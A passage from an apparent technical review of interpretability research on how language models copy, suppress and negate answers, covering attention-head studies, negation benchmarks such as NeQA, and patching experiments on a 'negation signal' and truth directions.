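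To trace the suppression, Yan and Jia split the attention output by source token. The parts from the earlier answers lowered those answers' scores. When the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the earlier answers, the late MLPs lowered those scores less, so the MLPs' suppression had depended on what attention carried from the earlier answers. The MLPs also raised the new answers' scores less. The model therefore uses the earlier answers to recall further ones as well as to avoid repeating itself.

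*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* found that attention heads often brought the finished answer to the final position. For songs and films, Yan and Jia found instead that middle-layer attention mainly raised the score of the artist's or actor's name, and the MLPs then promoted the answers. For cities, attention promoted the answers more clearly. The song and film results do not prove that the MLPs retrieved the answers, because the attention output may have already carried them in a form less readable to the logit lens.

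The late suppression resembles the behaviour of L10H7, but Yan and Jia measured whole attention layers and did not identify particular heads. They also used only one prompt template for each model and dataset. Like negated prompts, their task has several right answers and at least one that the model must avoid, but in their task the answer to avoid appears in the text.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

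Copying and recall compete when a prompt makes a false statement. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer, "Google", over the stored one, "Apple", in 96% of 10,000 cases. Several heads attended to "Google" and raised its score.

L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied about 70% of the effect in the opposite direction. They too attended to "Google", and helped "Apple" only by lowering the score of "Google". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight that each head gave to "Google" by 5, the share of prompts on which the stored answer won rose from 4% to about 50%. They called this a strengthening of factual recall, but lowering the score of one answer does not retrieve another, so "Apple" wins only if its score is already high enough.

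Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran most of these experiments and tried to reconcile them with two other studies, including *Copy Suppression*. The main effect replicated, and it held when they changed the word "Redefine" or the sentence structure. Strengthening random heads in the same layers did not produce it. The best multiplier for GPT-2 small was 10 instead of 5, but it gave only slightly more stored answers (5,274 out of 10,000, compared with 5,032). At a multiplier of 100, the model broke down and gave only 70.

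In the third study, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened heads in Pythia-1.4B on prompts about capital cities, and the model never gave the stored answer more than 20% of the time. Campregher and colleagues suspect that Yu's team increased the heads' attention to every token, while Ortu and colleagues increased it only to the false answer.

The studies disagreed about whether these heads suppress only answers that conflict with the model's stored facts or any answer the model is about to copy. Campregher and colleagues tested this by making the first statement true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress copying in general, but should do little harm if they suppress only false answers.

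"Apple" did become less likely. In GPT-2 small, the share of right answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at 10, and most of the other answers were words such as "the" or "also". This is good evidence for general copy suppression, which does not require the heads to distinguish true statements from false ones. In McDougall and colleagues' account, a head acts mainly on words that the model is already predicting, so the result does not mean that the heads suppress every word in the prompt. The multipliers also exaggerate the effect, and at normal strength these heads may reduce accuracy only slightly when the repeated answer is true.

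Campregher and colleagues found another reason to doubt that the intervention strengthens recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was part of the entity's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the right answer in 71% of these cases, but in only 23% of the others. Once the heads had suppressed the false answer, the model could often copy the right one from the name. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which seems to recall more of the facts from training.

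### Do the same heads matter in other models and on other prompts?

In a second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found a fault in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model completed correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The result held when Dotsinski and colleagues selected the prompts again, but the same kind of intervention had a much smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

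| Model and prompts | Stored answer, normal heads | Stored answer, strengthened heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original prompts | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, newly selected prompts | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-2 small, question format | 50% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B, original prompts | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, newly selected prompts | 15% | 22% |

In the question format, the same false statement was followed by "What company developed iPhone?" instead of a repeat of the sentence. This change alone helped GPT-2 small about as much as strengthening the two heads had. Much of the original competition therefore depends on repeated wording, which makes the model more likely to continue the sentence as before. The 64% is calculated over all 4,329 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% because they leave out more than 1,300 prompts on which the model gave neither the stored nor the false answer.

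In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the one head that strongly favoured the false answer had little effect, and strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored answer had a similarly small effect. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the choice between the answers depends on more heads in this model or direct logit attribution missed the important ones.

The heads' effects also vary by subject. In GPT-2 small, strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made the stored answer win mainly on prompts about cars, computers and the internet, where product names often include the company. Campregher and colleagues found even larger differences between kinds of answer in Pythia-6.9B, where one head in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the stored answer when it was a language. These effects almost cancelled out over the whole dataset, so an average would make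 the head look unimportant.

### How many components suppress a forbidden answer?

An instruction can also rule out an answer that the model would otherwise give. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7B-chat to complete facts truthfully in one word without using a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". The researchers split the vector at the final position into the outputs of 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the initial embedding.

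They copied each component's output from the run that forbade "California" into the run that forbade "Florida", and ranked the components by how much this lowered the odds of "California". On average over many facts, copying the top 35 together suppressed the right answer as strongly as copying all 1,057. These 35 were 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs. The 13B and 70B versions of the model needed 36 and 34, although they have more components. The researchers held all other outputs fixed, so these numbers include only components that act directly on the final prediction, and exclude any earlier components that determine which word the 35 suppress.

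## How well do models answer negated questions?

A negated question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not contain the answer to avoid, unlike an instruction not to say "California". Models have struggled with such questions since the first tests in 2019, and recent models still often give the answer that would be correct without the "not".

### Early tests on BERT

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment to test BERT, an early transformer that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. BERT should assign "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is a", and a lower one after "A robin is not a". Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. For the robin sentence, the larger model's top two predictions were "bird" and then "robin"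 without "not", and the same two words in reverse order with it.

BERT did much better on negated sentences that someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", where "easy" is the true ending and "difficult" the false one. The smaller model gave the true ending a higher probability in 87.5% of these sentences, and the larger model did so in all of them. On less natural sentences, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very", both models again scored zero. The test had only 16 items. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were more common in the training data, so BERT may have learned how people usually complete such phrases without learning how "not" changes their meaning.

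Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested stored facts with 42,867 negated fill-in-the-blank sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", with slightly more confidence in the false sentence. In the largest group, with about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT model's top prediction stayed the same under negation 45% of the time. It sometimes found an alternative, completing "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

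Models may answer negated questions poorly because negated sentences are rare in training data. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model recalled about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but got only about 20% right when it had to infer a new sentence from the pattern. It did equally badly on new affirmative sentences, so the problem was not specific to negation. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly.

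### Why did larger models do worse?

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two options each, so random guessing would score 50%. One question is "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of", with the options "speed" and "force". The right answer is "speed", because pushing on a pedal is an example of force.

The table shows results for some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on a sample of 100 questions. OpenAI gave the later series extra training to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. In the last column, the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

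| Model | Question only | With worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | 54% | 48% |
| GPT-3, largest | 33% | 65% |
| Later series, davinci | 31% | 89% |
| Later series, davinci-v3 | 71% | 98% |

Without reasoning, the largest GPT-3 did worse than the smallest, and worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the task in two. Suppose a model answers a share $q$ of the affirmative questions correctly, and switches to the other option on a share $s$ of the negated ones. If these are independent, its accuracy on the negated questions is

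$$qs + (1-q)(1-s).$$

The first term counts cases in which the model answers the original question correctly and gives a different answer to the negated question. The second counts cases in which it answers the original question incorrectly and repeats that answer for the negated question, where it happens to be correct.

A model that almost always ignores "not" may have $s = 0.1$. If it knows 60% of the original answers ($q = 0.6$), it scores 0.06 + 0.36 = 42%. If it knows 90%, it scores only 0.09 + 0.09 = 18%, because it more often picks the original answer, which is now wrong. With $s = 0.9$, a model that knows 90% of the original answers scores 82%. In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, $q$ grew fairly steadily with size, while the ability to distinguish negated from affirmative questions stayed near chance and then rose sharply. These trends can make accuracy fall before it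 rises. The formula explains the shape of the curve, but the researchers did not intend it to predict exact scores.

They also found that the amount of negation in the training data affects this pattern. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on reviews followed by statements such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". Larger models did worse on negated statements when only 0.01% of the training examples contained "not", but better when 1% did. So even a small share of negated examples can be enough for larger models to do better, at least when the training text uses the same sentence pattern as the test.

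### How often do recent models repeat the original answer?

Yoon and colleagues built their benchmark of 105,048 pairs of affirmative and negated prompts from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. The researchers wrote negated versions of each affirmative prompt using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means".

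The researchers started with 126,756 pairs and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, check each one. The negated prompt had to be grammatical, have one clear interpretation, and negate the whole original statement rather than part of it. This check removed 17% of the pairs. Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 240 pairs. Their majority judgement agreed with the model's at least 90% of the time on grammar and clarity, and 85% of the time on what the negation applied to.

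Each model answered the two prompts separately. The answer change rate is the share of correctly answered affirmative prompts for which the model gave a different answer to the negated version. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so the next table also gives the rate on the four text datasets alone, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Original prompts correct | Answer change rate | Change rate, text only |
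|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 54.8% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models changed their answers more often, so the inverse trend from NeQA does not appear here. But the two closed models did no better than the largest Gemma, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the much smaller OLMo on text. The comparison is imperfect because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, those it first answered correctly. Rates also varied with the kind of question. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 74% of cases on GQA but only 35% on SynthWorlds.

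When models changed their answers, the new answer was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time, such as one city in place of another. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged these answers and was told to ignore factual accuracy at this stage, so the new answer did not have to be true. For example, if a person has two occupations and the model switches from one to the other under negation, the switch counts as a change even though the new answer is also wrong. The change rate may therefore overstate how often models answer correctly.

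GPT-5.6 Luna was both a judge and one of the models tested, but there is little scope for bias in deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. Its decisions matched those of the human majority for 98% of a sample of Gemma's answers.

More seriously, Yoon and colleagues do not report whether Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna could reason before answering. In NeQA, prompting with worked reasoning raised one model's score from 31% to 89%. The new figures for the closed models therefore can't show how well they would do if they could first work out the original answer and then choose another.

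### Confident answers and default answers

Yoon and colleagues found that the average change rate across the six open models fell as the models' confidence in their original answers rose, although the strength and shape of the link differed between models. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, because knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should make it easier to avoid "Madrid". They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer.

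This is a correlation, and confident answers may come from different kinds of questions than uncertain ones. The researchers ranked confidence within each model but not within each dataset, so differences between datasets could explain part of the trend. A better test would compare confident and uncertain answers to questions with the same relation and wording.

Models also do worse when the answer to the original question is the one they give most often to negated questions of that kind, such as "Paris" for questions about capitals. Yoon and colleagues found that Gemma 3-12B's change rate was 34.2% when the two answers matched and 53.2% when they differed. The rate was lower for matching answers in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset.

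The method may exaggerate this gap. The researchers took the default answers from the same test results they then compared. If a model often repeats "blue" when asked what is not the colour of a blue shirt, those repetitions help make "blue" its most frequent answer. Choosing the default from a separate set of questions, and counting only the answers that changed, would give a cleaner comparison.

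### When the scores move but the answer stays wrong

A model can repeat the original answer even though negation has made that answer less likely. Zhou and colleagues used two measures to separate the effect of "not" from the final result. They tested six base models, which have had no extra training to follow instructions, on 648 prompt pairs (162 questions in four formats each).

For every pair, the researchers fixed one right answer to each prompt. For "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" the answer is "frog", and for "An animal that is not an amphibian is" it is "dog". They then calculated the logit difference

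$$\Delta = \text{logit(dog)} - \text{logit(frog)}.$$

Accuracy on the negated prompts is the share of pairs for which $\Delta$ is above zero with "not". Sensitivity is the share for which $\Delta$ is higher with "not" than with "indeed", even if it stays below zero.

The following invented scores show how the measures can disagree.

| Candidate | With "indeed" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| frog | 8 | 6 |
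| dog | 4 | 5 |
| snail | 3 | 4 |

Here $\Delta$ rises from −4 to −1, so the model is sensitive to the negation. "Frog" goes from about 55 times as likely as "dog" to less than three times as likely. But "frog" still has the highest score, so the model fails on accuracy. The answer change rate would also count this as a failure, since the model answers "frog" both times.

Accuracy on the negated prompts ranged from 45.2% for Mistral-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2.5, compared with 91.8% to 96.5% on the affirmative prompts. Sensitivity was between 95.1% and 97.8% in all six models. Negation therefore almost always moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough.

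Sensitivity is a lenient measure, because a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 5. It also compares "not" with "indeed", and "indeed" could itself raise the score of "frog". To test whether the result was due to chance, Zhou and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with random pairs of tokens and repeated the calculation 500 times for each model. The average shift for the real answers was larger than chance could plausibly explain (p < 0.002). This test shows that the shift depends on the answers but doesn't separate the effect of "not" from that of "indeed".

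Accuracy was also low partly because a single right answer was fixed in advance. It was much higher when Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and several wrong answers, as in their patching experiments. The figures of 45% to 58% therefore measure preferences between particular pairs of words and are not directly comparable with the answer change rates.

### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

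Few people would ask which city is not the capital of X, and almost any city would be a correct answer. Ettinger compared only a true ending with a false one for sentences such as "A robin is not a", because too many words could follow to measure how often BERT predicted one expected word. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT completed sentences of the form "The capital of X is not" with words such as "listed" or "known". They considered this appropriate, since such sentences are more common than ones that name a wrong city. A test that requires a city name would count these sensible completions as failures.

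A chat model may also treat "not" as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. The validation by Yoon and colleagues does not address this, because they told GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject questions for being unusual. Researchers could test it by stating in the prompt that the negation is intentional.

People's first reactions to such sentences can resemble BERT's. In the 1983 experiment behind Ettinger's test, researchers recorded a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits the preceding context. By this measure, "bird" fitted better than "tree" even after "A robin is not a". But this response occurs before people have had time to think, so it doesn't excuse a wrong final answer.

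Odd wording can't explain all the failures either. "Madrid" is wrong under any literal reading of the question about Spain, and one of the formats Zhou and colleagues used was the ordinary question "What is an animal that is not an amphibian?" NeQA avoids having too many possible answers by offering only two, and large models still scored below chance. However, some of its items are doubtful. For "Child does not want?", the right answer is supposed to be "marriage" and the wrong one "love".

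Negation also causes errors in tasks with practical consequences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites Elkins and Chun's audit of how models handle ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one. Questions about capitals are useful for testing whether a model applies "not" to a fact it knows, but their failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often users will encounter such errors.

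CondaQA, a 2022 benchmark, uses more natural material. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains a negation, along with three edited versions of that passage. One paraphrases it, one changes what the negation applies to, and one removes the negation. The model can find the answer in the text, so it doesn't have to choose among thousands of equally good alternatives. But this design tests reading comprehension more than recall of stored facts.

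The word "never" creates another problem because it adds a claim about time. Kolkata is not the capital of India today, but it was the capital under British rule until 1911, so it correctly answers "What is not the capital of India?" but arguably not "What is never the capital of India?" In the benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, 84% of the prompts that failed the check on what the negation applied to contained "never". About 57% of all the "never" prompts they had written failed this check, compared with less than 4% of the others. All three human checkers agreed on only 71% of the "never" prompts in their sample. After filtering, at most 13% of the benchmark's prompts contain "never", so the word has a limited effect on the overall rates.

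Models may handle two wordings differently even when they mean the same thing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy for negation by a prefix, such as "un-", and negation by the separate word "not". Accuracy on one form of negation may therefore poorly predict accuracy on another.

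## How does the word "not" reach the point where the answer is chosen?

"Not" almost always moves a model's scores towards a right answer, even when the model's answer stays wrong, so information about the negation must reach the final position. In "The Colosseum is not in the country of", that information can't travel through "Colosseum", which comes before "not". The heads at "of" could read it directly from "not", or they could read it from the words in between, after those words have taken it from "not". Most of the evidence favours the second route.

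### Reading "not" from the phrase it negates

Zhou and colleagues tested how early the negation can be detected at the words that follow it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and on the versions with "indeed", and recorded the residual stream at the last token of "amphibian". If "not" changes these vectors in a consistent way, a simple classifier should be able to identify which version a vector came from.

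Each vector has 4,096 entries, far more than the number of prompts, so a classifier could easily find a difference that arose by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore first reduced the vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and ignores which version they came from. In that plane, they used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates the two groups:

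$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\left(m_{\text{not}} - m_{\text{indeed}}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{not}}$ and $m_{\text{indeed}}$ are the groups' average vectors and $\Sigma$ measures how widely the vectors scatter within each group. A direction separates the groups well if their averages lie far apart compared with this scatter.

The researchers kept the direction from the layer where it worked best on the training data, projected the vectors from every layer onto it, and fitted a dividing line for each layer. They did this ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the data for testing. Accuracy was close to perfect by layer 4 of 32.

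This shows that the information is present at "amphibian" early on, but not that the model uses it there. Early attention heads often copy nearby words, and the classifier only has to separate "not" from "indeed", so it may rely partly on traces of "indeed". Zhou and colleagues also note that the vector could be the sum of one part for "not" and one for "amphibian". Such a sum would be easy to classify, but the model would still have to compute what the two mean together.

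*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) found a representation of negation in Gemma-2-27B that does not depend on one particular word. The researchers switched to this larger model after GPT-2 small performed near chance on their logic tasks. They used sparse autoencoders on sentences with invented words, so that the model could not rely on world knowledge. A small set of latents at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and the researchers could invert the model's logical state by changing these latents.

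Removing latents in early layers weakened the later representations by about 40%. The rest of their strength came from elsewhere or survived the removal. The experiment used invented words, which have no stored facts attached, so it can't show whether a model uses the same latents when it has to avoid "Italy".

### Through the relation to the final position

Yoon and colleagues used the swaps described earlier to calculate how much of the difference in the model's preference between a prompt and its negation depends on each route. The table gives the largest share that each route reached in any four neighbouring layers of the 48 in Gemma 3-12B. It covers 1,540 pairs in which the model had found a suitable alternative, with the six datasets weighted equally. The relation words, such as "the capital of", set the kind of answer.

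| Route | Layers with the largest effect | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" to the relation words | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| Relation words to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Other words to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Entity words to the final position | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "Not" directly to the final position | – | 1.3% |

The direct route from "not" to the final position has very little effect, at least within any window of four layers. A direct contribution spread over many layers would look small in each window, but it would have to be spread very evenly to match the effect of the other routes. The timing also fits an indirect path through the relation words, which pick up the negation in early layers and pass information to the final position in the middle layers.

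Yoon and colleagues caution that testing each route separately does not show that the routes form a single sequential circuit. For example, the information that the relation words send in layers 22 to 25 may not be the information they received in layers 8 to 11. A researcher could check this by blocking the first step and measuring how much of the second step's effect disappears. The other words also affect the final position as much as the relation words do, so the relation is probably not the only carrier.

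Yoon and colleagues changed the attention weights and the value vectors separately, and found that the entity words' effect came mainly from the weights. Under negation, the final position attends less to words such as "Spain". This happens several layers after the other routes have peaked, so it looks like a consequence of "not" having already reached the final position rather than another route to it.

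*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study for a workshop at ICML 2026, reached a similar conclusion from tests on pairs of original and negated facts in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. In both, negation first combines with information about the relation, and the result reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. Later layers then shift away from the original answer, partly by attending less to the entity. The study contrasts this process with a late switch that would reverse a finished answer at the final position. The agreement between the two studies is useful evidence, although both include models from the Gemma 3 family.

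This order also fits how models handle affirmative prompts, where Agarwal found that the relation takes effect at the final position well before the entity does. If "not" arrives with the relation, it is there in time to change how the final position reads the entity.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence for a similar depth in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they applied attention sink ablation to a few neighbouring layers around layer 14 of 32. This ablation also cuts off information unrelated to negation, but a more specific test, patching in the attention outputs from the affirmative prompt, also pointed to the middle layers.

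### The negation signal

What arrives at the final position could already be an alternative answer, such as "Paris", or only a general sign that the prompt contains a negation. To distinguish these, Yoon and colleagues calculated how negation shifts the residual stream at the final position for each pair of prompts:

$$\Delta h_i = h(\text{negated prompt}_i) - h(\text{affirmative prompt}_i).$$

They averaged the shifts within each dataset, and then across the datasets, to get a single vector $d$ for each layer. The shifts for questions about capitals, colours and relatives were closely aligned, whereas they should point in different directions if the final position received a specific alternative for each question. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, their average cosine similarity to $d$ was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A shift with that similarity has about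 73% of its squared length along $d$.

To test whether this common shift affects the answer, the researchers subtracted it from the final position of negated prompts in one layer and let the model continue:

$$h \leftarrow h - \beta d, \qquad \beta = 1.$$

With the subtraction at layer 24, Gemma 3-12B gave the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without it. The highest reported rate was 48.6%, around layer 25. The outputs of later attention layers and MLPs also moved towards their values on the affirmative prompts, although nothing had changed at any other position. Yoon and colleagues call this shift the negation signal.

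Removing the signal closed, on average, only 24.6% of the difference in preference between the negated and affirmative prompts, a smaller shift than the number of changed answers might suggest. For example, suppose the model favors "Madrid" over "Paris" by 1 in log-probability with "not", and favors "Paris" by 3 without it. Closing a quarter of that difference makes the two answers equally likely. A modest shift can therefore restore the original answer, but only when the model narrowly preferred the alternative.

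Unlike the fixed boost for each country described at the start, the same vector added to every prompt can lower the score of "Italy" in one prompt and "France" in another. The vector enters in the middle of the model, so later heads can combine it with the entity and the relation.

The average also includes any effect of adding a word at that place in the sentence, whatever the word means. Calculating a vector in the same way from prompts with "indeed" and subtracting it would show how much of the result is specific to negation.

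### Does the signal exist in other models?

Yoon and colleagues repeated the removal in three other models, with very different results. They later ran a second test on other layers of Llama and Qwen, using only the two datasets of factual questions. The second test kept applying the change while the model generated its answer, whereas the first changed only the last token of the prompt. The two parts of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

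| Model | First test: layer | Original answer, before and after removal | Difference closed | Second test: layer | Original answer after removal | Difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% → 40.1% | 22.1% | 18 | 50.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% → 41.8% | 24.6% | 24 | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% → 19.7% | −1.2% | 14 | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% → 11.6% | 0.5% | 16 | 11.1% | 5.0% |

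In Llama, the first test was probably too late in the model, at layer 24, which is three quarters of the way through. When the researchers tried every layer, the effect was largest at layer 13. Other components had probably already used the signal by layer 24, so removing it there no longer mattered. Layer 13 is close to layer 14, where Zhou and colleagues found that attention mattered most in the base version of the same model.

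Even at layer 14, the result for Llama is mixed. Removing the signal closed about a fifth of the difference, nearly as much as in the first test on Gemma. But Llama gave the original answer in only 21.3% of cases, little more than the 19.6% in the first test with no removal. In Qwen the effect remained small on both measures. The negation may reach Qwen's later layers through other positions, or through shifts that vary too much between questions for an average to capture. The evidence for a single negation signal is therefore good for the two Gemma models, partial for Llama and weak for Qwen.

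In the second test, the researchers also checked how the signal affects the answer. After removing the signal, they restored a small group of later heads and neurons to their normal values on the negated prompt. This reduced the share of original answers in Gemma 3-12B from 56.6% to 17.4%, so much of the signal's effect passes through these components. Restoring them also reduced the share in the other three models, by more than restoring random components did.

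### Can one vector contain what "not" applies to?

A signal common to all questions can mark that a negation is present, but not what it negates. Research on function vectors suggests that the second kind of information is harder to put into a single vector. A function vector represents a task that a model has picked up from worked examples. Researchers find the attention heads that matter most for the task, average each head's output at the last token over many prompts, and add the averages:

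$$v = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar{a}_{\ell,j},$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell,j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $A$ is the chosen set of heads. If adding $v$ to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task, the vector has captured it. A related method, the task vector, replaces the whole residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt that contains examples.

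Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried both methods on two tasks in GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. The first task was to find the negation word in a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often". The second was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to, which here is "call customer service often". They kept only sentences that the model had handled correctly when given ten worked examples.

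The vectors reproduced the correct answer in up to about 90% of cases in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen when the task was to find the negation word. They did so in 0% to 50% of cases when the task was to find the scope, depending on the model and the answer format. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that scope may be harder because it usually has several words. But the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when it only had to give the last word of the scope, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

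The good result for negation words calls for some caution. Even with ten examples, the two models found the word in only 62.0% and 64.3% of all sentences, both below the 64.7% of a simple baseline. These vectors also represent the task of looking for a negation, which is different from the effect "not" has on a factual question. The study did not test whether the vectors help a model answer such a question.

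### When the model has two sentences to compare

In some tasks, the model can apply the negation before it reaches the answer position. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to say whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

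Their hypothesis gives each sentence a polarity $p$, which is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. A further variable $m$ is 1 if both sentences describe the same event and 0 if they do not. The answer then depends on

$$r = m \times p_{\text{assumption}} \times p_{\text{claim}}.$$

In the example, $r = 1 \times (-1) \times (+1) = -1$, so the claim is false. If the claim also contained "did not", $r$ would be +1 and the claim would be true. If the claim were about PlaceB, $r$ would be 0 and the model should answer "unknown".

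Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for these variables at the end of the claim and at the token after "Answer:". Directions meant to carry the claim's polarity might, for example, carry the product of the two polarities instead. To rule this out, they also swapped in activations from prompts where the polarity of both sentences was flipped. This leaves the product unchanged, so the answer should change only if the directions carry the claim's own polarity. The table gives each variable's lowest success rate across such checks.

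| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Assumption's polarity | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Product of the two | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Same event or not | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |

Each sentence's polarity is easiest to identify near the end of the claim, while the product of the two polarities remains easy to identify up to the answer. This suggests that the model combines the negations early and mainly passes on the result. However, when both sentences describe the same event, the product determines whether the answer is "true" or "false", so the directions for the product at the answer position may simply represent the model's decision.

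The directions that Doan and colleagues found with "did not" also worked with other forms of negation in at least 98.3% of cases, including "failed to", which contains no negation word. Tariq and colleagues also found that some latents respond to several forms of negation. But only three of seven models did well on the task, and Doan and colleagues studied just two of those three, so their result may not hold for models that handle negation badly.

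The contrast with the negation signal may come from the task. When both sentences are in the prompt, the model can compare them before it has to answer. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the original answer, "Madrid", is not in the prompt, so the model cannot compare anything with it until it has begun to recall it.

### True and false statements with "not"

A complete statement such as "The city of Paris is not in Spain" contains everything the model needs to combine. Marks and Tegmark used such statements in 2024 to study how models represent truth. Researchers record the activation at the end of each statement and train a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones. The probe is a classifier that scores the activation along one direction, called a truth direction.

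*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. It measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that false statements almost always scored higher than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both.

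A score near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it suggests that the early probes detect whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris" and "Spain" do not match, so the probe classifies "The city of Paris is not in Spain" as false, just as it would without "not". The layers where this changes are consistent with the indirect route, in which the model processes "not" early but takes several more layers to combine it with a fact.

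Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two directions are involved. In their account, the activation for a statement is approximately

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ tracks truth in both kinds of statement, while the effect of $t_P$ reverses under negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) estimates both from four versions of each fact: affirmative and negated, each true and false. The difference between true and false gives one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Their sum points along $t_G$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $t_P$.

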